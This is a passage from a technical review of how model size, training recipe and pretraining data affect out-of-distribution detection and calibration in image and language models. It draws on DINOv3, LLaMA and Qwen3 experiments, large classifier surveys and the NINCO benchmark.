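|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99.4% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% | 86.4% | 91.9% | 96.9% |
| ImageNet-200, SSB-hard | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% | 61.7% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet-200, NINCO | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% | 61.2% | 83.8% | 91.0% |

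Each increase in model size clearly improved both detectors on near-OOD images. On house numbers, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, the small model was already almost perfect and the larger ones did slightly worse. The Gaussian detector misordered 0.3% of pairs with S and 1.7% with L.

ReSCOPED reached 94.3% with a frozen DINOv3-L when CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar one. Fort and colleagues had needed labels and full fine-tuning, which they argued was important for near-OOD detection, to reach 96.23% on the same pair. A strong enough backbone can therefore achieve most of that performance without fine-tuning.

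The small model loses much more in out-of-distribution detection than in ordinary accuracy. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper that introduced the family, reports ImageNet accuracy of 87.0% for S and 90.2% for L, using corrected test labels. The gap is about three points, whereas the Gaussian detector's AUROC on NINCO differs by almost 21 points. A developer who compared only the models' ImageNet accuracy could easily conclude that the small one was nearly as good.

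### The choice of detector matters less as the backbone grows

Averaged over the two ImageNet-200 tests, the detectors differed by 9.3 points with DINOv3-S, 3.7 with B and 0.5 with L. Barkley and colleagues' main finding is that this gap shrinks as the backbone grows. Their plots for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 suggest that this happens because a larger backbone spreads the familiar data out somewhat but moves unfamiliar inputs even farther from the center, where a crude detector can find them too.

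The detectors did not converge in every test. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, they were practically tied at every size, so there was no gap to close. On the house numbers, the gap grew from 0.3 points with S to 1.4 with L. The evidence for convergence comes mostly from the ImageNet-200 tests and one of the two text tests below.

Choosing a detector is hard for someone deploying a small model. The Gaussian detector was better on ImageNet-200 with S, but ReSCOPED was better with B, so a result from one size did not hold at the next. Choosing well requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs, which developers usually lack. Even the better detector averaged only 70.7% with S, while the worse one averaged 88.2% with L. Large backbones have limits too. Li and colleagues estimate that even with the largest DINOv2, any detector would have more than 5% error on one benchmark.

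### The smaller DINOv3 models are students

Barkley and colleagues compared three DINOv3 models of different sizes (S, B and L), all of which Meta distilled from a single model with 6.7 billion parameters that it had trained and frozen. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how well a model with 21 million parameters would detect unfamiliar images if it were trained without distillation.

A small DINOv3 model trained from scratch might well do worse than a distilled one. The closest evidence comes from DINOv3's predecessor. In *DINOv2* (2023), a distilled ViT-L scored higher on all 12 benchmarks than the same network trained from scratch. Nobody has run that comparison on these detection tests, but if distillation also improves detection, and helps the smallest models most, then size would have a larger effect among independently trained models than the table suggests.

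The shared teacher removes some differences that usually accompany size, such as different training data, but not the difference in training compute. All the students took the same number of training steps, and L needs almost 14 times as much computation as S to process an image. Training a small student for 14 times as long could show whether L's advantage comes from its parameters or from the extra computation, but the released models include no such student.

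How a model was trained can matter as much as its size. Barkley and colleagues also compared three generations of DINO at size B, over nine pairings of small-image datasets. The Gaussian detector averaged 96.1% with DINOv1, 97.5% with DINOv2 and 99.0% with DINOv3. With DINOv3-S, it averaged 98.4%, higher than with either of the older models, though DINOv3-S is about a quarter of their size. But on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, DINOv3-B scored lower than DINOv2-B (92.3% versus 95.2%).

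### Language models from 0.6 billion to 65 billion parameters

For text, Barkley and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba, and the much older BERT. They averaged each model's features over all the tokens of an input. In CLINC150, the familiar data are requests that a virtual assistant supports, and the unfamiliar data are requests it does not. In the SST test, the familiar data are movie reviews and the unfamiliar text comes from other sources.

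| Backbone | CLINC150, Gaussian | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Gaussian | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1% | 81.5% | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.7% | 86.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.3% | 90.0% | 95.1% | 94.9% |

On SST, ReSCOPED scored 17.5 points lower than the Gaussian detector with the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.2 points lower with the largest. The unsupported requests in CLINC150 were harder to detect, and both detectors did better on them with the larger Qwen3 models. But BERT with the Gaussian detector had the best result on SST, although BERT has about one thirty-sixth as many parameters as Qwen3-4B. The Qwen3 models may differ in more than size, so these results are weaker evidence about the effect of size alone than the DINOv3 results.

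*SCOPE* (2026) also found that detection generally improved from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters in the earlier Qwen2.5 family. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), which fine-tuned language models as detectors, found that larger ones generally performed better, with a partial exception at 3 billion parameters. All these experiments measure whether unfamiliar text can be detected from a model's features, which is different from whether a language model can detect its own wrong answers.

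*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) covers a range that extends to much larger models. It uses last-token features from four frozen LLaMA models from Meta. With movie reviews as the familiar data and other datasets as the unfamiliar text, the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of at least 99.1% at every size, so a larger model could improve the result very little.

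For a near-OOD test, they treated half of CLINC150's banking requests as familiar and the other half as unfamiliar, then did the same with its travel requests. A detector might have to accept requests to transfer money but flag questions about a balance. The table gives results for cosine distance, which compares the directions of feature vectors and ignores their lengths. (The paper labels the error rate FAR@95, but its definition matches FPR95.)

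| Model | Banking, AUROC | Banking, FPR95 | Travel, AUROC | Travel, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 89.1% | 58.7% | 88.7% | 73.8% |
| LLaMA-13B | 90.3% | 51.4% | 92.2% | 73.0% |
| LLaMA-30B | 91.0% | 42.4% | 92.8% | 52.3% |
| LLaMA-65B | 95.6% | 20.0% | 97.6% | 7.6% |

Much of the improvement came between 30 billion and 65 billion parameters. With the Mahalanobis distance, the 30B model was no better than the 7B model on banking requests (89.5% against 89.6%), but the 65B model reached 95.1%. Anyone who tested only the three smaller models with this distance would have concluded that size hardly mattered for banking.

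With movie reviews as the in-distribution data, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose from 90.5% at 7B to 93.9% at 13B, then fell to 88.1% at 30B and 77.6% at 65B. The 65B model's features still separated the same texts almost perfectly. A frozen language model has no classifier, so Liu and colleagues used the probability of the first token of each label's name. Models that have not been fine-tuned often fail to produce those names, which makes the score unreliable.

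Fine-tuning gave roughly the same improvement as a ninefold increase in size, with far fewer resources. After training on only five labeled examples per class, LLaMA-7B reached 96.2% on banking and 97.4% on travel with cosine distance, about the same as the frozen 65B model. Compression can make detection worse. When Liu and colleagues stored the frozen 7B model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32, its Mahalanobis AUROC on movie reviews fell from 99.1% to 95.5%, a bigger change than any difference between the four model sizes on that test.

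### An explanation from geometry

Liu and colleagues explain the success of cosine distance by how embeddings, the feature vectors of whole sentences, spread out in space. They measure this with anisotropy, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of $n$ different sentences:

$$\text{anisotropy} = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\,\Big|\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \cos\big(e(x_i), e(x_j)\big)\Big|$$

A value near 1 means that all the embeddings point in nearly the same direction. On CLINC150, the value was 0.999 for RoBERTa-large and 0.47 for LLaMA-7B. The angle between any two requests in RoBERTa is therefore small, whatever they are about, and carries little information. Even after fine-tuning, RoBERTa tended to mistake questions about bills for questions about a bank balance, while LLaMA usually told them apart. On banking requests, the cosine AUROC was 79.3% for the fine-tuned RoBERTa and 96.4%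 for the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B.

This plausibly explains the difference between those two models, but not the effect of size. RoBERTa and LLaMA-7B differ in training objective and data as well as in size, and Liu and colleagues did not measure anisotropy for the larger LLaMAs, so the jump at 65B remains unexplained. Detection can also still work when embeddings lie in a narrow cone, because AUROC depends only on the order of the angles, not on how much they differ. With newsgroup posts as the familiar data, frozen RoBERTa had a cosine AUROC of 99.8%, the same as LLaMA-7B.

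### A Vision Transformer with 22 billion parameters

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Google, 2023) covers the widest gap in size. It compares ViT-22B with ViT-L, which is roughly 70 times smaller, after fine-tuning both on ImageNet. It also includes Plex-L, a ViT-L that adds an efficient form of ensembling and a layer that models label noise, both meant to improve its uncertainty estimates. The paper tests out-of-distribution detection on photographs of places and calibration on ImageNet images with artificial corruptions.

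| Model | AUROC, unfamiliar places | Accuracy, corrupted images | ECE, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 83% | 70.1% | 5% |
| Plex-L | 83% | 71.3% | 2% |
| ViT-22B | 88% | 83.7% | 1% |

The larger model was better on all three measures, but a gain of five points in AUROC is modest for such a large increase in size. Plex-L got most of the improvement in calibration with hardly any improvement in accuracy, and it detected unfamiliar places no better than the plain ViT-L. If the same holds elsewhere, a small model's calibration is easier to improve than its out-of-distribution detection.

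Model size may not be the only cause of the five-point difference. In a separate experiment on estimating distances in road scenes, the same paper compares ViT-22B with a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same data and a ViT-L trained on less data. Performance improved from ViT-L to the 4-billion-parameter model and again to ViT-22B, which the paper attributes to both model size and data. The paper's detection test has no intermediate model, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of data.

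### Where the larger model does worse

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) tested image models trained first on a larger dataset and then on ImageNet. Three of the model families include both a base and a large version. The table gives the average FPR95 over five sets of unfamiliar images, where lower is better. The relative Mahalanobis distance is an input's distance to the nearest class minus its distance to the familiar data as a whole. ViM combines features with logits.

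| Score | ViT, base | ViT, large | CLIP, base | CLIP, large | DeiT3, base | DeiT3, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 53.7% | 44.8% | 49.0% | 45.0% | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| Maximum logit | 40.7% | 29.8% | 51.9% | 43.6% | 64.3% | 65.9% |
| ViM | 36.1% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 28.0% | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.6% | 26.9% | 32.5% | 29.3% | 36.6% | 37.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 35.7% | 25.3% | 33.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% | 36.6% |
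| Nearest neighbors | 47.7% | 34.3% | 32.5% | 30.1% | 37.0% | 35.9% |

Increasing model size helped ViT a great deal and CLIP somewhat. In DeiT3, a family of Vision Transformers with a different training recipe, the large version was slightly worse than the base version on four of the six scores and slightly better on the other two. None of these changes exceeds 2.2 points, so it is safer to say that size had almost no effect on DeiT3's detection of unfamiliar images than that it did harm.

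Results are similar in industrial inspection, where the unfamiliar inputs are defective products, although scores there are already close to the maximum. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports an AUROC for spotting defective items of 99.50% with DINOv3-S, 99.82% with DINOv3-B and 99.85% with DINOv3-L. Two 2026 papers tested the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 teacher. *ReFP-AD* (2026) reports 98.2% and 96.8% on two defect datasets, slightly below the 98.6% and 97.3% it obtained with the much smaller DINOv2 model, the largest in that family. *SubspaceAD* (2026) also found no improvement from the larger model when the detector had only a few normal examples to learn from. Neither result isolates the effect of size, because DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained differently.

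Some reports of larger models failing on unfamiliar inputs concern accuracy rather than detection. *OODBench* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL, which answers questions about images, on unusual scenes. The version with 2 billion parameters was more accurate than the one with 7 billion on three of four datasets, by up to 6.4 points. This result doesn't show whether the larger model was also worse at detecting that the scenes were unusual.

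Training recipes can also change detection when model size stays the same. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) examined torchvision, a widely used library of image models whose developers later released retrained versions. The newer versions were more accurate on familiar images but significantly worse at detecting unfamiliar ones, and Xiong and colleagues traced the decline to the training recipe. Comparing a small model from one release with a large model from another could therefore make size appear to help or hurt detection when the recipe was responsible.

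## Surveys of hundreds of published image classifiers

Comparing many models makes the result depend less on any one training recipe. Libraries such as torchvision and timm offer hundreds of image classifiers for download, most of which sort photographs into the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. Researchers score these models on the same task and look for properties that the best ones share. They don't have to train anything, so they can cover 500 models where a controlled experiment might cover ten.

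These surveys usually summarize their results with a Spearman correlation, which compares the models' rankings on two properties, such as accuracy and AUROC. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, −1 means they are opposite, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Size, pretraining data and training recipe vary together across these models, so a correlation between size and out-of-distribution detection can't show that size is the cause. The models also weren't chosen as a representative sample. A library may hold 50 EfficientNets and only six Swin Transformers, and the overall correlation then mostly reflects the families with many published versions.

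### A separate test for each model

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 classifiers in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*. They took their unfamiliar images from ImageNet-21k and tried to remove every class that overlapped with the 1,000 familiar ImageNet classes. For example, they dropped "bear" because ImageNet has "brown bear", and "pool table" because its pictures usually show pool balls.

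They wanted to avoid a bias in an earlier test, ImageNet-O, which consists of images that one particular network, ResNet-50, was confident about. ResNet-50 naturally does badly on it, and all the other models did better. Galil and colleagues therefore graded difficulty separately for each model. For every unfamiliar class $\bar{y}$, they averaged the model's confidence $\kappa$, usually its maximum softmax probability, over 150 images:

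$$s(\bar{y}) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{x \in \bar{y}} \kappa(x)$$

A high average means the model tends to mistake the class for something familiar. The classes were sorted from lowest to highest average, and 11 evenly spaced windows of 1,000 classes were taken from the list. Level 0 holds the 1,000 easiest classes for that model, level 5 is the median, and level 10 holds the hardest. The final AUROC at each level uses 50 other images per class.

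Every model's AUROC fell as the level rose, and came close to chance at level 10. A large Vision Transformer, ViT-L/32, performed best at every level. Some classes were hard for every model. For example, every model labeled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a familiar class that viceroys have evolved to resemble. But most unfamiliar classes appeared at all 11 levels across the models, so a class that one model detects easily can be among the hardest for another. An engineer who collects difficult images with a cascade's large model may therefore miss the ones that fool its small model.

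Scores are harder to compare when each model has its own test, but they can still be compared at level 10, which contains each model's hardest classes. Suppose model A scores 60% on its level 10 and model B scores 55% on its own. No group of classes is harder for A than its own level 10, so A would score at least 60% on B's hardest classes, compared with B's 55%. A similar argument works for level 0, but neither argument applies to the levels in between.

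### Accuracy and size as predictors

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was the best predictor of detection, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.73 at levels 0 to 8. Among the most accurate fifth of the models, the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43. Some drop is normal in any group with similar accuracy, because small differences from other causes then determine how the models rank. But developers usually choose among good models, where accuracy is a weak guide. A better predictor within this top group was how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones on familiar images, which correlated with detection at 0.54 to 0.77. Developers can measure this without any unfamiliar data.

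The number of parameters had a correlation of 0.45 with detection at level 5. Galil and colleagues' companion study of 523 models examined confidence on familiar images instead. Across all the models, accuracy and size each had a near-zero correlation with ECE, and accuracy had a correlation of 0.03 with the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

These averages combine strong trends in opposite directions. The table draws on both surveys to show the correlation between parameter count and each ability for seven architecture families. Positive values mean that larger models did better. The number of models is from the companion study.

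| Family | Models | Detecting unfamiliar classes | Separating right answers from wrong | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 31 | 0.91 | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| Swin | 6 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | 0.89 | −0.63 | −0.47 |
| ResNet | 33 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| EfficientNet | 50 | 0.47 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Res2Net | 9 | −0.85 | −0.68 | 0.60 |
| Twins | 6 | −0.94 | −0.14 | 0.89 |

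Larger EfficientNetV2 models were better at detecting unfamiliar classes but worse at recognizing their own mistakes on familiar ones. Larger Twins models were better calibrated but worse at detecting unfamiliar classes. Several of these families are too small for firm conclusions, and a rank correlation shows the direction of a trend but not its size, so −0.94 could reflect a tiny decline. The training method can also change the direction of the trend. Larger XCiT models were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (−0.79), but among the versions trained by distillation, larger models were somewhat better (0.35).

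EfficientNetV2-XL is more accurate overall than a ViT-B/32 without pretraining, but no confidence threshold gives EfficientNetV2-XL 95% accuracy on the images it keeps. The ViT exceeds 95% at any threshold where it keeps fewer than half of the images. The ViT is therefore the better first model for a cascade that needs 95% accuracy on the images its first model keeps.

More pretraining data did not reliably help on familiar images either. In eight pairs of Vision Transformers that differed only in whether they were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, Galil and colleagues found that this pretraining raised the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by just 0.16 points. Plex-L, a Vision Transformer designed for good uncertainty estimates, was pretrained on 4 billion images and reached an AUROC of 87.7%. Eighteen ordinary Vision Transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k beat it, including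 two small ones with 22 and 36 million parameters. Galil and colleagues could not identify what the successful training recipes had in common, apart from a batch size of 4,096, which they doubt explains so large a difference.

### Why the surveys disagree about accuracy

Two narrower surveys reached almost opposite conclusions. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) covers 56 versions of ResNet-50, so architecture and size are fixed and only the training varies. Averaged over 21 detectors and eight sets of unfamiliar images, accuracy had a correlation of −0.04 with FPR95. The relation is not flat, though. As accuracy rises, the error rate first falls and then climbs again, as these examples show:

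| Training recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 54.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| Milder adversarial training | 70.5% | 86.0% | 51.6% |
| Original recipe | 76.2% | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% | 40.8% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% | 58.9% |
| Newer torchvision recipe | 80.9% | 74.3% | 62.9% |

Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network. Stronger alterations reduce both accuracy and detection more, so the two rise together in the first three rows. AugMix mixes altered copies of the same picture. CutMix pastes part of one picture into another and mixes their labels. The newer torchvision recipe combines CutMix with several other techniques. It produced the most accurate of the 56 networks, which also had the second-lowest AUROC. The study found that such training confines the network's features to a smaller space,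 which may make unfamiliar images harder to distinguish.

The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for the most variation in AUROC (34%). The combination of network and detector accounted for 21%, more than the network alone (10%) and the detector alone (7%) together. A training recipe can therefore worsen one detector's results without worsening another's.

At the other extreme, Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that accuracy closely predicted detection. They tested 25 pretrained networks without fine-tuning them. They classified each image using the labels of the 20 most similar training images, and detected unfamiliar images using similarity to the single closest training image. Among the CLIP models, a straight-line fit between accuracy and AUROC accounted for at least 92%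 of the variation in AUROC on each of the four benchmarks (R-squared ≥ 0.92).

This figure applies only to CLIP models, which all learned from images and captions in the same way and differ mainly in size, architecture and amount of data. On the CIFAR datasets, the R-squared was 0.95 for CLIP and 0.82 for models pretrained on ImageNet. The method also links the two measurements, because both depend on whether similar images lie close together in the same feature space. Even within CLIP, the trend mixes the effects of model size and training data. When Adaloglou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the frozen features, the AUROC on a near-OOD test rose from 79.2% for the base Vision Transformer to 86.3%, 89.8% and 90.4% for three larger ones. However, the two largest had also learned from 2 billion image-caption pairs instead of 400 million.

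Whether more accurate models are also better at out-of-distribution detection depends mostly on how the models differ. Accuracy and detection improve together when the features get richer and the training method stays the same, but changing only the training method on the same network can raise accuracy and worsen detection. The 525 classifiers differ in both ways, which is consistent with the moderate correlation between their accuracy and detection performance.

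The results also depend on the choice of score. Galil and colleagues mainly used the maximum softmax probability, which depends on the same logits as the model's answer. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found that this score's error rate generally fell as accuracy rose across 26 classifiers. When the best detector was used for each model, the link disappeared. Accuracy made little difference among models trained only on ImageNet, while most of those pretrained on ImageNet-21k did clearly better.

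Accuracy and OOD detection can still be correlated when the training recipe varies, however. *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) compared Vision Transformers trained only on ImageNet with different amounts of augmentation, dropout and weight decay, three ways to prevent a network from memorizing its training data. With the largest logit as the score, accuracy and detection had a rank correlation of 0.88. The harm in the ResNet-50 survey therefore seems to come from particular techniques rather than from varying the recipe.

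### Calibration when familiar classes look different

The survey evidence favors large pretrained models more consistently for inputs that still have a correct label, like the infrared cat. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained models, which had 3 million to 600 million parameters, on images in several styles or from several sources. They then tested each model on a style or source they had held out. With one dataset, they fine-tuned the models on cartoons, photographs and sketches and tested them on paintings and other art.

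Larger models and larger pretraining datasets gave fewer errors and a lower expected calibration error (ECE). Both measures fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. The older VGG networks and the MLP-Mixers did not follow this trend, and EfficientNets were worse calibrated than expected from it. The gains in accuracy could be large. On one dataset of household and office objects, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 62.7% accuracy, and the best specialized training algorithm raised this to 64.7%, while a large Vision Transformer with ordinary fine-tuning reached 87.4%. The Vision Transformer differed from the ResNet-50 in architecture, size and pretraining data.

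This is compatible with the near-zero correlation between size and ECE in the study of 523 models, which used familiar test images and tested each model as published. Naganuma and colleagues fine-tuned all their models under one protocol, which removes some of the differences between training recipes. But all their models were pretrained, so they could not tell whether size helps without pretraining. Roschewitz and colleagues' results for models trained from scratch suggest that it doesn't.

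Handling new styles well also doesn't imply good detection of new classes. Naganuma and colleagues found that ResNets pretrained with the newer torchvision recipe were consistently more accurate on shifted images than those pretrained with the original recipe. In the ResNet-50 survey, the newer recipe produced nearly the worst detection of all. A developer who chose it so that the pet door would recognize cats in infrared might make the door worse at detecting foxes.

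### Test sets that contain familiar objects

A benchmark can also count a correct answer as an error if its out-of-distribution images contain objects from the classes the model was trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes in 400 random images from each of the common out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet classifiers. They left out unclear cases.

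| Test set of "unfamiliar" images | Share containing a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| The set used for the 525 classifiers | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the whole class is familiar under another name, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the picture happens to include a familiar object, like a plane in a photograph labeled "sky". This makes strong models look worse than they are. One test photograph shows a flying fox, a kind of bat that is truly unfamiliar, with oranges in the background. A Vision Transformer recognized the oranges and was confident, which the benchmark counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low, so the benchmark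 counted this as a correct detection of an unfamiliar image.

Removing such images from four popular test sets cut the Vision Transformer's FPR95 by more than half in some cases. On Species, it dropped by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance and by 25.6 with the maximum softmax probability, so the contaminated version had also made the difference between the two detectors look too small. Over 85% of one strong detector's apparent misses on Species contained a familiar object.

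Familiar objects in the out-of-distribution classes probably affect the survey of 525 classifiers most at its hardest levels. Galil and colleagues defined a class as hard if it makes the model confident, as a class full of familiar objects does. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the set still contained "orange tree", although "orange" is a familiar class. Some of the near-chance performance at level 10 may therefore be correct recognition. This may also help explain why accuracy stops predicting detection at levels 9 and 10.

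Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to get a clean test. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image themselves. In Barkley and colleagues' tests, the larger DINOv3 models had an even greater advantage on NINCO than on SSB-hard, so this kind of contamination doesn't explain the advantage.

### Unfamiliar classes in the pretraining data

Conversely, the pretraining data may include the supposedly unfamiliar classes. All the unfamiliar classes in the survey of 525 classifiers come from ImageNet-21k, so any model pretrained on that dataset has probably learned labels for many of them. The same concern applies to Fort and colleagues' CIFAR results, because ImageNet-21k also covers many of the CIFAR classes.

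NINCO can be used to partly test whether pretraining helps only because the model has already seen the outlier classes. Of its 64 classes, 55 overlap with a class in ImageNet-21k and nine do not. If earlier exposure were the only reason, pretraining should help little with those nine. Bitterwolf and colleagues report error rates for both groups, and seven of their models come in versions with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. The table gives the difference in FPR95 between the two versions, in percentage points. A positive number means the pretrained version made fewer errors.

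| Model | Softmax, 9 new classes | Softmax, 55 overlapping | Mahalanobis, 9 new classes | Mahalanobis, 55 overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 13.5 | 18.3 | 24.9 | 33.8 |
| Swin V2-B | 6.1 | 20.9 | 18.8 | −1.8 |
| DeiT3-B, 384 pixels | −2.5 | 6.8 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| DeiT3-B, 224 pixels | 1.3 | 6.2 | 14.6 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 12.7 | 18.3 | 28.3 | 14.2 |
| Big Transfer | 4.5 | 12.1 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
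| EfficientNetV2-M | 14.1 | 14.6 | 3.5 | −1.1 |
| Mean | 7.1 | 13.9 | 21.2 | 13.5 |

With the softmax score, pretraining helped more on the overlapping classes in all seven cases, and about twice as much on average, as would be expected if earlier exposure accounted for part of the benefit. With the Mahalanobis distance, pretraining helped more on the nine new classes, both on average and for every model except the ViT, so earlier exposure can't be the whole explanation. However, nine classes are very few, and Bitterwolf and colleagues urge caution because the two groups also differ in difficulty. They saw no substantial difference between the groups in how much pretraining helped.

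A model can also fail to detect a class as out-of-distribution when its pretraining data included that class. The Galápagos fur seal is one of NINCO's classes, and ImageNet-21k has a label for fur seals. A Vision Transformer that classifies images into the ImageNet-21k categories labeled 92% of these seals correctly. Another Vision Transformer with the same pretraining was fine-tuned on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include sea lions but not fur seals. With that model, the Mahalanobis distance method classified 98% of the seals as in-distribution.

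Researchers cannot easily list the classes that a model trained on billions of web images has never seen, so Naganuma and colleagues left most such models out of their main comparison. They cite earlier work showing that LAION-2B, a dataset used to train some CLIP models, contains pictures much like the sketches in one of their test sets.

### Good results on NINCO, failures on blank images

The best result on NINCO came from a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and scored with the Mahalanobis distance. Its FPR95, averaged over the 64 classes, was 27.5%. The same model had an FPR95 of 51.9% with the softmax score, and a version without pretraining had 60.0% with the Mahalanobis distance. Combining pretraining with the Mahalanobis distance does not reliably work well for other networks. Pretraining an EfficientNet on 300 million images made it more accurate but raised its FPR95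 with the Mahalanobis distance from 68.1% to 87.4%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also ran 17 simple checks with synthetic images, such as plain black, white or grey rectangles, stripes and noise. A detector failed a check if it accepted more than 10% of the images as familiar. Pretrained models generally failed fewer checks. But the Mahalanobis distance failed several of them on at least 21 of the 26 models. It accepted every black, white and grey image when used with a pretrained ConvNeXt, while the ordinary softmax score accepted none. A blocked or broken camera at the pet door could produce such an image.

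Müller and Hein traced many of these failures to details of training. They tested 296 Vision Transformers, and the best of those pretrained on ImageNet-21k had an FPR95 below 30% on NINCO with the Mahalanobis distance. But whenever developers had fine-tuned such a model at the higher of two learning rates, it failed the synthetic checks, wrongly accepting 20% to 80% of the images. Some of these failing models were among the most accurate in the study, at over 84%, while some models with only 79% accuracy made almost no errors on the synthetic images. The models that did well on both tests had usually been pretrained with strong weight decay and fine-tuned at a low learning rate.

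Without any fine-tuning, the same networks still accepted 40% to 90% of the synthetic images, and all of them did worse on NINCO than after fine-tuning. In language models, frozen features were best for inputs that plainly don't belong, but this pattern did not hold for these image models with this detector. Frozen features can still work well with a different score. Adaloglou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of a large Vision Transformer and computed a score from all the classifier's logits. This gave an AUROC of 95.2% on NINCO, compared with 91.3% for the fine-tuned version.

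## Theoretical limits that larger models do not remove

Some of the failures on blank images depended on the learning rate used in fine-tuning, so better training could prevent them. Li and colleagues argue that other failures would remain, because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. A network trained to tell cats from dogs does not need to learn how either differs from a fox, and a detector built on that network can use only what the network has learned.

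### Ordinary features and confident labels

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an input's features are, and the maximum softmax probability measures confidence in a label. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues built small examples where this difference matters.

A ResNet-18 trained on three of the CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy. Fur alone would separate cats from the other two classes, so the network could reach this accuracy without learning what separates cats from other furry animals. When it was tested on dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as out-of-distribution gave an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. More photographs of the same three classes would not necessarily help, since the network can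 classify them accurately without learning the difference between cats and dogs.

A network can also be highly confident about inputs that look nothing like the classes it was trained on. A small network trained only on automobiles and trucks labeled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labeled real trucks.

A classifier can also have low confidence on familiar inputs. If a photograph shows both a cat and a dog, a good classifier should have low confidence in either label, but a softmax threshold would flag the photograph as unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues tested how well these photographs could be distinguished from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 60%.

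### The oracle test

A detector can fail because the network never learned the relevant distinction, or because the detector doesn't use a distinction the network did learn. To distinguish these causes, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has, and tested it on held-out images. If even the oracle can't separate the two groups, the features probably don't contain the difference.

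They also gave the Mahalanobis distance some help. They found the directions in which the features of the familiar and unfamiliar images vary most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC. If $A$ stands for AUROC, the error of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance then splits into three parts:

$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{missing features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}$$

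Suppose the oracle scores 92%, the Mahalanobis distance with selected directions scores 85%, and the ordinary version scores 72%. Of the ordinary version's 28 points of error, 8 come from missing features, 13 from irrelevant features that obscure the useful ones, and 7 from other causes.

Across four networks trained on ImageNet, selecting the directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two Vision Transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the best directions depended on which unfamiliar images the network had to detect. Directions chosen to detect one set worsened detection of two other sets, so a developer can't choose the best directions in advance.

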